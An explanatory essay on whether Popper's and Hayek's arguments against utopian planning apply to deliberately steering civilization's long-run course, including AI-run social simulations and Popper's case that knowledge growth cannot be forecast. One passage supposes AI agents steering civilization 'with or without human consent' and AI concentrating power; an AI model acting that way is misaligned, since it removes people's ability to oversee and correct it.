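# Popperian and Hayekian objections to the deliberate steering of civilization

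## What it means to steer a civilization, and who objected

Deliberate steering is a farsighted effort to choose the large-scale, long-run course of a civilization. Some writers on artificial intelligence think no society has ever managed this but that one soon might, because advanced AI could supply the foresight and coordination people have lacked. In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) gave reasons to distrust grand projects of social design. They had ideal states and planned economies in mind. It is unsettled whether their reasons also count against steering, and whether AI changes the answer.

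### The claim that someone could take the reins

In *The Choice Transition: On the emergence of history's reins*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) put the claim in its most general form. They begin by asking what you would talk about if you had to explain how the world worked at some date. For ten billion years ago, the answer is physics, with galaxies forming and supernovas producing heavy metals. For ten million years ago it is biological evolution, and for ten thousand years ago it is culture and the spread of ideas. Each of these forces gave rise to the next without any foresight about what would follow. Even early cultural change happened mostly without people understanding what they were doing, although they were able to plan. People made cheese long before they knew about bacteria, and kept taboos without knowing what the taboos protected them from.

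Humans can look ahead, but so far they steer well only on small and medium scales. They can plan a building or a mass vaccination campaign and get roughly what they planned. Hardly anyone tries to decide what international politics should look like in fifty years, and those who try usually fail. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D remark that a world with nuclear weapons and climate change is probably not what people in the 1870s wanted for their great-great-grandchildren.

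They give three reasons for this: people understand little about how their actions affect the long run, mostly care about shorter-term results, and coordinate badly. All of these are matters of degree, since people have made serious attempts to shape the world at large, including the framing of the US constitution, the campaign to abolish slavery, the rise of communism, and the founding of the United Nations. Some of these attempts succeeded, but the number of supporters and the competence of the leaders don't seem to explain very well which ones did. In line with Popper's views, every one of them had important consequences, over decades, that nobody expected.

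Where choice does not shape a civilization, other things do. Some are natural constraints, and some are laws and institutions that people once chose and can no longer easily change. Others are systems that nobody chose. For example, many separate people want to eat meat, markets respond, and the result is factory farming, which many of the same people may find repugnant.

A Choice Transition, in the essay's sense, would be the shift to a world where deliberate steering has become the dominant influence and stays so. For this to happen, an agent or a coalition with enough power has to meet three conditions:

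1. It is farsighted enough to understand and shape new forces as they emerge.
2. It cares significantly about long-term consequences.
3. It can coordinate well enough to carry out what it thinks would be good.

The world today falls far short on all three. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D still guess that such a transition is very likely for some agent at some point. They also think anyone would be unlikely to reverse it, since an agent that could foresee rival forces could also keep out the ones it did not endorse.

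AI might help meet the conditions for steering. Better models of the world could improve foresight. AI assistants could negotiate for people or companies and bring back only finished agreements to approve, and AI inspectors could verify that a party was keeping a commitment without leaking its secrets. AI agents might also do the steering themselves, with or without human consent. A less welcome possibility is that AI makes coordination easier by concentrating power, since rulers who no longer need workers to generate wealth have less reason to share power with them. If AI automates research, all of this could happen quickly. But competition among AI-led businesses could also become so fierce that nobody can pursue anything except efficiency and growth, leaving less room for steering than there is now.

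An immortal dictator or a single AI system could steer a civilization, but so could a large number of people with conflicting aims, provided they saw disruptive developments coming and could agree to head them off. Most decisions could stay with individuals, and a liberal democracy with a sufficiently informed electorate might be enough. New forces could keep appearing, so long as people understood and accepted them before they became influential. C. S. Lewis had imagined something much darker in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where a ruling caste of "Conditioners" shapes posterity as it pleases. *The Choice Transition* acknowledged Lewis's influence in a later comment, which said that its version of steering needs no ruling minority and does not assume that people could perfectly control their descendants.

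They also say that they are describing the transition, not recommending it, which is mostly true. But in an appendix they call a human-led transition, reached before the hardest problems of controlling AI arrive, "a promising target", and they suspect that some of the best outcomes would come from a broad coalition that got there before any single actor could seize control. Others recommend steering outright. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes ways to improve civilization's trajectory and to delay events that would force it onto one path.

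### Vienna, Christchurch and London

Popper took up a lectureship in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1937. He made the final decision to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in March 1938, on the day he heard that Germany had invaded Austria, and worked on it into 1943 (Kierstead 2019, *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies*). He called this book and its companion, *The Poverty of Historicism*, his "war effort". He wrote in response to fascism, but he attacked what he took to be the philosophical roots of totalitarianism in general. On his reading, Plato held that all social change is decay and designed a state to stop it. Hegel and Marx held that history follows laws that make its future course predictable, the belief that Popper named historicism. He also disagreed with his contemporary Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist in London who argued that democracies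 had to plan society as a whole to survive.

Popper did not at first use the Soviet Union as an example of remaking a whole society, though it is the example most readers now think of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that when he wrote these works he classed at least the early Soviet experiments as gradual reform, the kind he approved of, and that he became an unambiguous opponent of Soviet communism only later. Classicists attacked his reading of Plato and found real errors in his scholarship, but the case against remaking societies does not depend on whether he got Plato right. His leniency towards the Soviet Union is more awkward, because it shows that even he found his distinction between good and bad reform hard to apply.

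Hayek, who taught in London from 1931, came to the subject through a dispute among economists. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) dates its beginning to 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not calculate. He reasoned that machines and raw materials would have no market prices unless private owners traded them, and that without prices a planner could not tell an economical use of steel from a wasteful one. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, both socialists, accepted that planners need prices but argued that a socialist state could have them without private ownership of industry. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) defended Mises's view that a complex economy cannot do without prices. He argued that advocates of central planning, and many mathematical economists, reasoned as if the relevant knowledge were already available.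 If it were, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic, but no single mind ever knows all the relevant facts. Economists now call this difficulty the knowledge problem. A year earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek had warned a wider public that planning a whole economy would eventually destroy political freedom.

Popper and Hayek were allies. Popper wrote in his acknowledgements that his book would not have appeared without Hayek's interest and support, and Hayek then offered him a post at the London School of Economics.

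### Three targets

Designing a society from a blueprint, centrally planning an economy and influencing the long-run future are different projects, and an argument that defeats one may not defeat another. They are easy to confuse because all three involve somebody trying to decide how things will go for many other people.

A blueprint is a picture of a finished society together with a programme for remaking existing institutions to match it. Popper called such a programme utopian engineering. Central planning is narrower, and means that one authority allocates the resources of an entire economy according to a single plan. Hayek pointed out that everybody who runs a business or a household plans, so the argument was about whether one authority should plan or many people should plan separately, not whether to plan at all. A government at war may direct most of its economy without wanting a new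 kind of society, and a reformer could draw up a blueprint for a society of completely free markets.

Influencing the long-run future requires neither. The framers of the US constitution affected life two centuries later without allocating raw materials or prescribing what the country should look like in 1990. Such an effort presupposes only that the future could go more than one way. *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (Moynihan 2026) shows that this idea took a long time to develop, and Popper was among its firmest defenders. "The future depends on ourselves," he wrote, and he hoped to show how people might become the makers of their fate once they stopped posing as its prophets. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen 2014) argues that the primary division in Popper's political thought is between historicists, who think they can read the course of history,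 and social engineers, who think people can change it. Popper sided with the engineers, and his complaint against the utopians came afterwards, as a dispute within that camp.

The arguments of the 1940s were aimed at blueprints and central planning, and anyone who wants to use them against long-run steering has to show that they reach that far. There are reasons to think some do. Hayek himself said that his problem was not peculiar to economics and arose with language and most of our cultural inheritance. The first condition for a Choice Transition is foresight about forces that do not exist yet, which Popper thought nobody could have wherever new knowledge drives the change. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D expect that an effective transition would probably lead at some point to lock-in of values, a state in which nobody can change them any more. A society in that state would share the feature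 Popper most disliked in Plato's republic. Permanence also raises the stakes, because there might be no later government to undo a mistaken Choice Transition in the way that a government can abandon a failed five-year plan.

Other considerations weigh against extending the old objections to the steering of a civilization. Hayek's planner needs detailed knowledge, such as why canvas bags are scarcer than paper ones this week, or has to plan without it. Someone who only wants to prevent an arms race doesn't need that kind of detail. This does not make the task easier overall, since a broad question about the next century may be harder to answer than a detailed one about next Tuesday. And if many people do the steering without a single plan, much of what Hayek said against one directing authority does not apply as it stands. Roughly, the more a proposal fixes an end state or gives the decision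 to one body, the more of the old case applies unchanged.

### Where Popper and Hayek part company

Popper supported designed reform. He thought a government should pick out a particular evil, such as unemployment, change an institution to deal with it, watch what happens and correct the mistakes. He called this method piecemeal engineering. He also wanted an active state, with institutions to protect "the economically weak from the economically strong" and a minimum income for all citizens. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of Hayek tend to regard social engineering of this kind as counterproductive and a danger to freedom. Popper moved a little in their direction in later editions of *The Open Society*, where he preferred adjusting the legal framework to direct intervention because he thought intervention always adds to the power of the state.

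Hayek's distrust was more fundamental. He devoted much of his career to spontaneous order, a pattern that results from many people's actions but that no one designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* explains his idea by comparing the belief that an authority must decide the price of rice to the belief that an authority must decide what sound people make to refer to rice. Hayek wrote that people stumbled on the price system and that they rely every day on rules and symbols whose meaning they do not understand. He still wanted government to maintain a stable framework of law. He also granted that spontaneous order and deliberate organization always coexist, but added, in a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friedrich Hayek*, that we cannot mix them "in any way we like".

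Popper allows a great deal of steering, as long as it proceeds by steps that somebody can check and undo. He also wanted people to examine their traditions and decide whether to keep them. A Hayekian will worry that a reformer who does this, even patiently and one institution at a time, may discard a rule that was useful in ways nobody had noticed. One can therefore accept Popper's case and reject much of Hayek's.

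Their writings contain five objections that an advocate of steering has to answer:

1. Nobody can properly test a design for a whole society, because when everything changes at once no one can tell which change caused which result (Popper).
2. Nobody can forecast the long-run course of a society, because that course depends on knowledge people do not have yet (Popper).
3. The knowledge that a planner would need is scattered among millions of people, and much of it never takes a form that a central authority could collect (Hayek).
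4. Many useful rules and institutions evolved without a designer, so people who redesign them may destroy something whose purpose they never understood (Hayek).
5. Directing a whole society towards a common goal requires concentrated power, and those who hold such power can silence the critics who would have told them about their mistakes (both).

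## Popper on remaking a whole society at once

Popper argued against utopian engineering in chapter 9 of *The Open Society* and, more technically, in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He had already made the argument in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society". *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reposts the lecture, partly for programmers who want to tear down working software and build something perfect.

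Popper opposed the view that politicians should settle on an ideal society and draw its blueprint before deciding what to do. The argument for this view is that rational action needs an aim, and a step that looks sensible by itself may lead away from what we want in the end. Popper found the argument convincing and attractive, and therefore dangerous. The piecemeal engineer he favored may also have an ideal society in mind, but draws blueprints only for single institutions, such as health insurance or an arbitration court.

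Popper objected that nobody has the knowledge that a total redesign of society requires, and that attempting one is a poor way to get it. He rejected the objection that ideals can never come true, because people have achieved many things that others had declared impossible. In 1940, he thought that preventing armed aggression between states was "not even a very difficult problem".

### Why a total redesign teaches so little

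A defender of utopian engineering can concede that planners lack the necessary knowledge but argue that only experiments will supply it. On this view, the experiments must be large because modern societies are large and interconnected, and socialism in one village would show very little about socialism in a country.

Popper agreed about the village, but he thought it was a mistake to suppose that a small experiment has to be a small utopia, with the whole structure of life rebuilt for a few hundred people. People experiment on society all the time, such as when a government introduces a new tax or changes how it treats prisoners, or when somebody opens a shop. These experiments happen under the realistic conditions of ordinary society and leave nearly everything else as it was.

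An experiment in Popper's sense compares the expected result with the actual one. When the two differ, the experimenter has to work out why, and a total redesign makes this very difficult. If a government changes the schools, the courts and the ownership of land in the same few years, no part of the society stays as it was to serve as a comparison. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on part of *The Poverty of Historicism*, says that people learn so little from very big mistakes partly because they cannot attribute the results to particular measures.

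Suppose a society has ten institutions, and a government can either reform each one or leave it alone. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible societies, including the existing one, in which nothing is reformed. A government that reforms all ten at once observes only one of the 1,023 alternatives, so it cannot tell what each reform did. If average income then rises by 5 per cent, every reform may have helped a little, or nine of them together may have added 12 points while the new land law took away 7. The government sees the same figure in both cases, and in the second it will keep a land law that is making people poorer.

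How many societies a government would have to observe to learn what each of the ten reforms does depends on how the reforms interact. If their effects add up, eleven observations are enough, one of the old society and ten of societies that each change one institution. If pairs of reforms can also help or hinder each other, there are 45 pairs to consider and 56 quantities to estimate. All 1,024 societies are needed only if every combination might behave differently. A total redesign supplies a single before-and-after difference, which is far too little on any of these assumptions. The government could look at more than income, and check exam results for the schools and harvests for the land law. That helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem, because a bad harvest might come from the land law or from a new transport ministry that failed to deliver fertilizer.

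A single reform, unlike the remaking of a whole society, can be tried in part of a country first. In a country with twenty regions, the government might draw lots and introduce a new unemployment insurance scheme in ten of them. If employment has risen two years later by 3 percentage points in those ten and by 2 points in the rest, the best estimate of the scheme's effect is 1 point, because the regions without it indicate roughly what would have happened anyway. With only twenty regions, the difference could be luck, and people may have moved across a regional border to get the benefit. Still, the government can repeat the trial, and if the scheme does harm, the ten regions can drop it.

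Trying a reform in some places while leaving others unchanged is a better experiment than the ones Popper usually described. He recommended changing one institution at a time, but said little about such comparisons. If a country changes only its insurance law, but does so in the year of a financial crash, it will still struggle to know what the law did. Much of the advantage of piecemeal reform comes from the comparison, so including it strengthens Popper's case.

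### What happens to the planners

Popper also thought that planners would rarely get as far as carrying out their plan and interpreting the result. Every reform has some unwanted side effects, and he suggested, as a rough sociological law, that a reform strengthens its opponents in proportion to its scope. A very large reform therefore produces many surprises at once. The planners respond with emergency measures, which bring surprises of their own, and soon they are doing things that nobody intended, which Popper called "unplanned planning". The Bolsheviks, for example, took power in 1917, suppressed private trade, and by 1921 had to let markets back in under the New Economic Policy, so those years did not show how their original plan would perform.

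People are the least predictable part of the plan. If they do not behave as the new institutions require, the planner may try to change them too, through education and propaganda. Popper thought this removed any remaining way to test the design, because if citizens are unhappy in the new society, the planner can always conclude that they are not yet suited to it.

The planners also stop hearing about their failures. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so whoever is in charge has to ignore many complaints. Popper thought that in suppressing the unreasonable ones they would inevitably suppress the reasonable ones too. Even a benevolent dictator who sincerely wants to know whether the measures are working would have this problem, having made it unwise for anyone to say that they are not. Meanwhile, powerful people have staked their careers on success. Popper allowed,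 however, that democracies defending themselves in a war can take sweeping measures without silencing criticism.

Finally, the work takes so long that the aim changes before anyone finishes it. *We can work it out* (Alexander, 2024), the closing part of an LSE Press book on the open society, illustrates the timescale with London's Elizabeth Line. People first suggested the ideas behind this 42-kilometre railway in 1919, and it opened in 2022. Rebuilding a whole society would take generations, and the later ones may not want what the founders wanted. If they change the goal, some earlier steps will have led away from the new one, and their successors may change it again. Popper concluded that the method makes sense only for somebody who believes that there is a single unchanging ideal and that reason can discover both the ideal and the best means to it.

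Some of these points are stronger than others. The claim that nobody can identify ten separate effects from a single outcome is close to a matter of logic. The claims about improvisation and silenced critics are generalizations about how people in power behave, and a patient or unusually open government might be an exception. The point about changing aims applies fully to anyone who wants to steer a civilization over centuries towards a particular end state, but it hardly applies to someone who wants to make sure that later generations can still choose.

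### Scale or method

Popper thought that wholesale planning works where piecemeal work has already supplied the experience. An engineer can plan an entire factory in advance, he explained, only because earlier engineers made all kinds of mistakes on smaller jobs. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he put no limit on the scope of piecemeal reform. It could extend to a country's constitution, and a series of piecemeal reforms might even change its class structure.

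Cornelissen argues that Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering is hard to sustain. Popper wrote that the knowledge for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present", and that we must reform institutions little by little "until we have more experience". Both phrases suggest that a wholesale reform could one day be rational. And if a successful experiment justifies a larger one, then scale is not what separates good engineering from bad. Popper answered that the piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while the utopian has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. Cornelissen points out that this difference in attitude is a much vaguer criterion than the one Popper gave for telling science from pseudo-science.

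We can make the criterion more precise by asking, before a reform begins, whether the reformers have named a result that would count as failure, whether anyone will be able to tell what the reform did, and whether anyone can undo it. These are questions about method, so Popper was right that method is what matters, but larger reforms tend to do worse on them.

The problems with large reforms need not all get worse together, though Popper tended to treat them as one. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920 and repealed the ban by another amendment in 1933. Because the reform covered the whole country, no ordinary American state could serve as a clean comparison, and historians still argue about its effects on health and crime. Yet Americans could see enough of what was going wrong to change their minds, and they had a constitutional way to undo the ban. A large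 reform can therefore be hard to learn from and still be possible to reverse. People trying to steer a civilization will never have an untouched comparison, because there is only one civilization to observe, but they might keep the ability to reverse what they have done.

Popper assumed that when a blueprint for one institution goes wrong, "the damage is not very great". Harman (1999), writing from the Marxist left about genetically modified crops, objected that under modern capitalism apparently small changes of the kind Popper approved can have devastating consequences. Popper's assumption holds for most insurance schemes, but not for everything that one company or ministry can do. Mistakes that nobody survives raise a separate problem for trial and error.

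Small reforms can also add up to a bad system. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* makes this point about American health care, drawing on a book by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav. Legislators passed a measure to fix one problem, then passed more measures to fix the problems it created, and after decades of this the country had a system that is both overcomplicated and fragile. Popper could reply that these legislators followed only half of his method, since they kept adding reforms and seldom withdrew the ones that had failed. That seems right, but every measure acquires beneficiaries who will defend it, so undoing a small reform is often much harder than Popper supposed. *Fine Tuning Policy* also calls it a "pretty heroic assumption" that reformers can usually disentangle causes and effects, even when they proceed one step at a time, and it often is one when there are no comparison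 regions.

Some critics think Popper's caution has itself done damage. Kaminer (2024), in *The subjugation to contingency*, traces a "fear of the plan" from Popper through later French-inspired theory, and argues that planners harmed their own discipline by embracing contingency. Popper's argument does not support a general fear of plans. He thought wholesale design works when it can rely on a long record of experience, and a city designing a whole sewer network can rely on the record of other cities' sewers.

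### Reforms that only work together

A more serious difficulty for changing one institution at a time is that some reforms help only in combination. Health insurance supplies a good example. One possible reform requires insurers to accept everybody at the same price, including people who are already ill. Another requires everybody to buy insurance. Suppose the net benefits are as follows, in invented units:

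| Insurers must accept everyone | Everyone must buy insurance | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | +5 |

If insurers must accept everyone but nobody has to buy insurance, healthy people wait until they fall ill to buy it, and premiums climb. If everyone must buy but insurers can charge what they like, the sick face ruinous bills. Suppose a careful reformer follows Popper's advice exactly. She tries the acceptance rule, sees a loss of 2 and withdraws it. She then tries the requirement to buy, sees a loss of 1 and withdraws that too. She has made no error in either trial, but she ends at 0 when combining the two rules would have gained 5. Adding up her two results would wrongly lead her to expect −3 from the combination.

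Popper's best reply is to treat the pair as a single reform and try it somewhere. A government with enough regions could introduce neither measure in some, each measure alone in others, and both in the rest, which would fill in all four rows of the table. Something like this happened in the United States. Massachusetts already required insurers to accept people who were ill, and in 2006 it added subsidies and a requirement to buy insurance. Four years later, Congress passed a similar national law and had one state's experience to draw on.

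Popper's rule of changing one institution at a time is therefore too strict. A better rule would be to change the smallest set of institutions that will work together, in only as many places as are needed to show the result. This keeps most of what he wanted but leaves two problems. Some combinations cannot be tried region by region, because they involve a currency or an army. Trial alone also will not find the right combination, because there are too many to test. Ten institutions yield 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so somebody needs a theory about which reforms depend on each other before the trials start.

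Alexander argues more broadly, on the same basis, that Popper offered a false choice between tackling single problems and completely reconstructing society. This left out the many cases in which solving one problem affects others. Alexander calls the approach suited to these cases multifaceted social engineering and explains it with an analogy from evolutionary biology. Each point on a landscape represents a possible set of policies, and its height represents how well society does under them. A piecemeal reformer always steps uphill and so reaches the top of the nearest hill, which may be far lower than the highest mountain. Every small step from there leads down, so to reach the mountain a society may have to cross a valley, accepting worse conditions for a while. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the social reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after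 1945. Roosevelt and Attlee each had a vision of the society they wanted but did not try to plan all of it.

The picture correctly shows the danger of getting stuck, but it is less helpful about how to get out, because the reader can see the higher mountain and the reformer cannot. In the valley, where conditions are worse, a reform that will bring benefits in ten years looks much like one that has failed. Utopian planners have long asked for patience on these grounds. Popper could therefore accept a temporary decline if there were a reason, from theory or from experience elsewhere, to think that conditions would end up better than before, and a date by which they should have started to improve.

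By those standards Alexander's examples look rather Popperian. Roosevelt campaigned in 1932 on a promise to try a method and, "if it fails, admit it frankly and try another". The Supreme Court struck down his central scheme for industry in 1935, while Social Security survived. Attlee lost office in 1951, after which the Conservatives returned most of the steel industry to private owners and kept the National Health Service. Critics remained free to speak, and voters could keep the reforms they wanted and reject the rest. Alexander has shown that reform can be much bolder than the phrase "one institution at a time" suggests, but the examples do not support reforms that nobody can undo.

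Alexander also finds a weakness in Popper's claim that we "cannot possess" the knowledge needed for large-scale planning. Popper's only stated reason was that we have too little practical experience of it, so more experience might supply the knowledge. Alexander thinks the Soviet Union provided that experience and that its failure supports Popper's claim. Soviet planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make, and if the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, workers made the other 200 anyway.

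The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, for a reason Popper himself gave. Alexander attributes the failure partly to the planners' lack of local knowledge and partly to the leaders' paranoia. Both explanations seem plausible, but the two causes were present together in one country, so we cannot tell from the overall result how much each contributed. The same problem arises when a society is remade in the opposite direction, from planning to markets. In 1990 East Germany adopted West Germany's currency, laws and markets almost overnight, and West Germany, which was rich and democratic, paid much of the bill. East German industrial output roughly halved. Economists have blamed the exchange rate, the rapid rise in wages, the loss of customers in Eastern Europe and the state of the factories. Because all of these arrived within months of one another, economists have never fully settled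 how much each contributed.

### Whether AI can supply the missing experiment

If Popper's claim is that we lack experience, as Cornelissen and Alexander both suggest, then a good enough substitute for experience would weaken it. Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper’s Piecemeal Engineering*, notes that Popper admired bold new theories but demanded caution in action. The contrast makes sense, because a wrong revolution kills people, while a wrong theory only embarrasses its author. With a simulated society, a government could try even the most radical design without putting real people at risk.

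In principle, a simulator could run all 1,024 societies from the earlier example. It could compare two that differ only in their land law and measure the effect, which no real government can do. It could also test every pair and every set of three reforms to find those that work only together. If its results were accurate, the argument that no one can trace the effects of a total redesign would mostly fail. Researchers have begun to build such simulators from language models by giving many copies of a model different personal histories and letting them answer questions, work, trade or vote.

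Karten and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used a simulated society to design taxes. Language models played up to a hundred workers, with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census statistics, and decided how much each would work. Another language model acted as the planner, proposing income tax schedules and revising them in response to the workers' choices. It found schedules that produced more total welfare than a standard formula from tax economics. But the researchers measured welfare only inside the simulation, and nobody has checked whether real workers would respond to those taxes in the same way. The study therefore shows that a planner can optimize a simulated society, but not that it can predict how a real one would behave.

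Piao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, worked on a larger scale, with more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions. They simulated a universal basic income and a hurricane, among other things, and reported that the outcomes agreed with real-world findings. This is more encouraging, but people had already studied these kinds of event, and the language model's training data may well have included accounts of them. The agreement therefore cannot show how well the simulator would do on a society that no one has described.

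Peng and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy directly in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They built simulated "twins" of real Americans from each person's answers to a long series of earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The twins were more accurate for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's.

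Policymakers may care more about averages than about individuals, and simulations have predicted averages better. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, and its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85. Later models are stronger and may do better. Yet the twins' pattern of errors is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace public criticism with simulation. A simulated public that varies too little, and represents poor people and people with strong political views least well, will tend to leave out the complaints that Popper thought planners most needed to hear.

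None of these four studies validated its simulator on a change outside past experience. Peng and colleagues came closest by asking new questions, but the people they asked lived under familiar institutions. Such validation is hard to get because language models learn how people behave from records of societies that have existed, and a total redesign is supposed to produce one that has not. If it succeeds, it will also change what people want and what they think is normal. Extra computing power does not solve this problem, because more runs make the results look more precise without correcting the errors the runs share. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that farmers will work just as hard under the new land law. Half of the 1,024 simulated societies have that law, so the error affects all 512 of them.

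To find such errors, the government can have the simulator predict the result of a real reform in a few regions, publish the prediction beforehand, and compare it with what happens. If the simulator does well, the government can test it on a slightly larger or stranger reform. Popper described a similar process in engine design, where engineers build a model, adjust it many times, and trust their plans only within the range of what they have tried. Used this way, AI would make piecemeal engineering considerably more ambitious. A simulator with a good record on regional trials could pick out three or four promising combinations from the 165 pairs and triples, including perhaps a pair that a careful reformer would have rejected twice. That record would provide little evidence about a society with ten new institutions, since none of the trials would have taken place in one.

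## Popper on why the growth of knowledge cannot be forecast

Popper based his best-known argument against historicism on the claim that no method of predicting a society's future, including simulation, can account for what the society will discover later unless the predictor discovers it first. Historicists look for what Popper called the "rhythms", "patterns", "laws" or "trends" of history (quoted in Understanding Society's *Revisiting Popper*, 2009). The standard example is Marx's forecast that socialism would replace capitalism.

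The argument comes from the preface that Popper wrote for *The Poverty of Historicism* when it appeared as a book in 1957. He said there that the main text had shown only that historicism was "a poor method", but that he could now refute it "for strictly logical reasons". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
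2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

### What nobody can know in advance

Few people dispute that knowledge changes history. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and seven years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. A forecaster in 1930 who knew every country's birth rate and steel output could still have been badly wrong about the politics of 1950.

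The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge needs more support, though Popper thought it was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if somebody in 1930 had worked out how fission happens, fission would have been part of the knowledge of 1930.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's remark is true only because of how he defines future knowledge. A professor might similarly tell a class that they won't know all the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's remark likewise doesn't show that people will one day know things we don't know now. The article still expects that they will, given how often it has happened before. The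 claim that they will seems best treated as a very well-supported generalization from experience, not as a theorem.

People can also foresee a discovery without being able to make it. Mises Wire mentions that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century with no idea how to build a set. Popper's remark rules out fully predicting how a discovery will work, but leaves open predicting whether it will happen, when, and what will follow from it. Somebody trying to steer a civilization usually cares more about the consequences. For example, a planner could predict that cheap fusion power would hurt oil exporters without knowing how to build a fusion reactor.

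A vague idea of a future discovery helps less than it might, because it rarely comes with a date or a probability. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, but nobody could have told a government of the time whether to expect them in ten years, in two hundred or never. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who was as well qualified to judge as anyone, still dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms.

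### Why a machine cannot get ahead of itself

Popper conceded that his short defence was not a proof. He said he had found one, and he published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

A machine given a complete description of itself and its surroundings at noon cannot predict with certainty what it will print at one o'clock. To be sure of the answer, it would have to work through everything it will do in that hour, including this calculation. It cannot run through its own steps faster than it takes them, so it reaches the answer at one o'clock at the earliest, too late for a prediction. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors that influence one another, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its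 own future knowledge.

The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*, found the point about calculators reasonable. He also accepted Popper's argument that tiny differences in starting conditions can produce indefinitely large differences later, so that we cannot say how precisely we would have to measure the present to forecast the future to a given accuracy. Popper took both points as evidence that the universe is not deterministic. But Maynard Smith noted that the mathematics of chaos gives the same unpredictability in fully deterministic systems, and the machine in the example could be deterministic too. So even if the future is already settled, advocates of steering still face these limits on forecasting it.

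The limit on self-prediction, however, applies only to complete and guaranteed predictions of a predictor's own results. A machine can still predict a good deal about its results before it has them. A chess program cannot list the moves it will play tomorrow, because the positions have not yet arisen, but it can predict that it will beat a beginner. The proof also does not rule out a fast predictor anticipating a slow one. A sufficiently advanced AI might predict what human physicists will find over the next thirty years, but it would do so by finding it first, and the society would then contain the AI as well as the physicists. Better machines can therefore extend what people are able to foresee, but nobody in that society could say what the AI was going to discover next.

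### Steering without prophecy

Popper's argument applies to historical developments only so far as new knowledge influences them, and he said it was "perfectly compatible" with testing social theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. People forecast one another's behaviour all the time. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* gives the law of supply and demand as an example, and a city that doubles the price of parking can safely expect fewer parked cars. Some admirers therefore overstate what Popper refuted. Routledge, which publishes the book, quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan's verdict that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

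Popper argued separately against predicting history from its trends. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that no laws govern the passage from one historical period to the next. A trend can last for centuries and then stop, because it depends on conditions that may change. Mises Wire replies that we might know one fact about history, such as that capitalism is doomed, even if we cannot foresee most of it. This is logically correct, but anyone who claims to know such a fact has to give some reason to think no future discovery will overturn it, and Marx did not know what economists and engineers would learn after his death.

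None of this yet shows that steering is impossible, because control does not always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature and turns the heating on when the room is too cold, even if its designer never thought of what made it cold. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D asked that steerers be able to understand and shape new forces as they emerge. A coalition that noticed changes quickly and responded well might manage that without long-range forecasts.

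The thermostat has advantages that governments lack. It can measure the temperature it controls, heating reliably makes the room warmer, and it acts within minutes, while a cold room does little harm. People in government may disagree about what to measure, and may not know whether a policy will raise or lower it. Governments are also slow. If a dangerous activity doubles every year and a law against it takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, the activity will be eight times as large when the law takes effect. If it doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as large, and a law that suited the original problem will probably be useless. So reacting can replace forecasting only when the reaction is fast compared with the change and the first instance of the problem is survivable.

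When a society can't safely wait and react, rough probabilities may be enough to decide on a precaution. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. An estimate of 3 to 30 per cent is therefore precise enough to justify it, but an estimate of 0.01 to 30 per cent leaves the decision open. Forecasts about unknown technologies often have ranges that wide.

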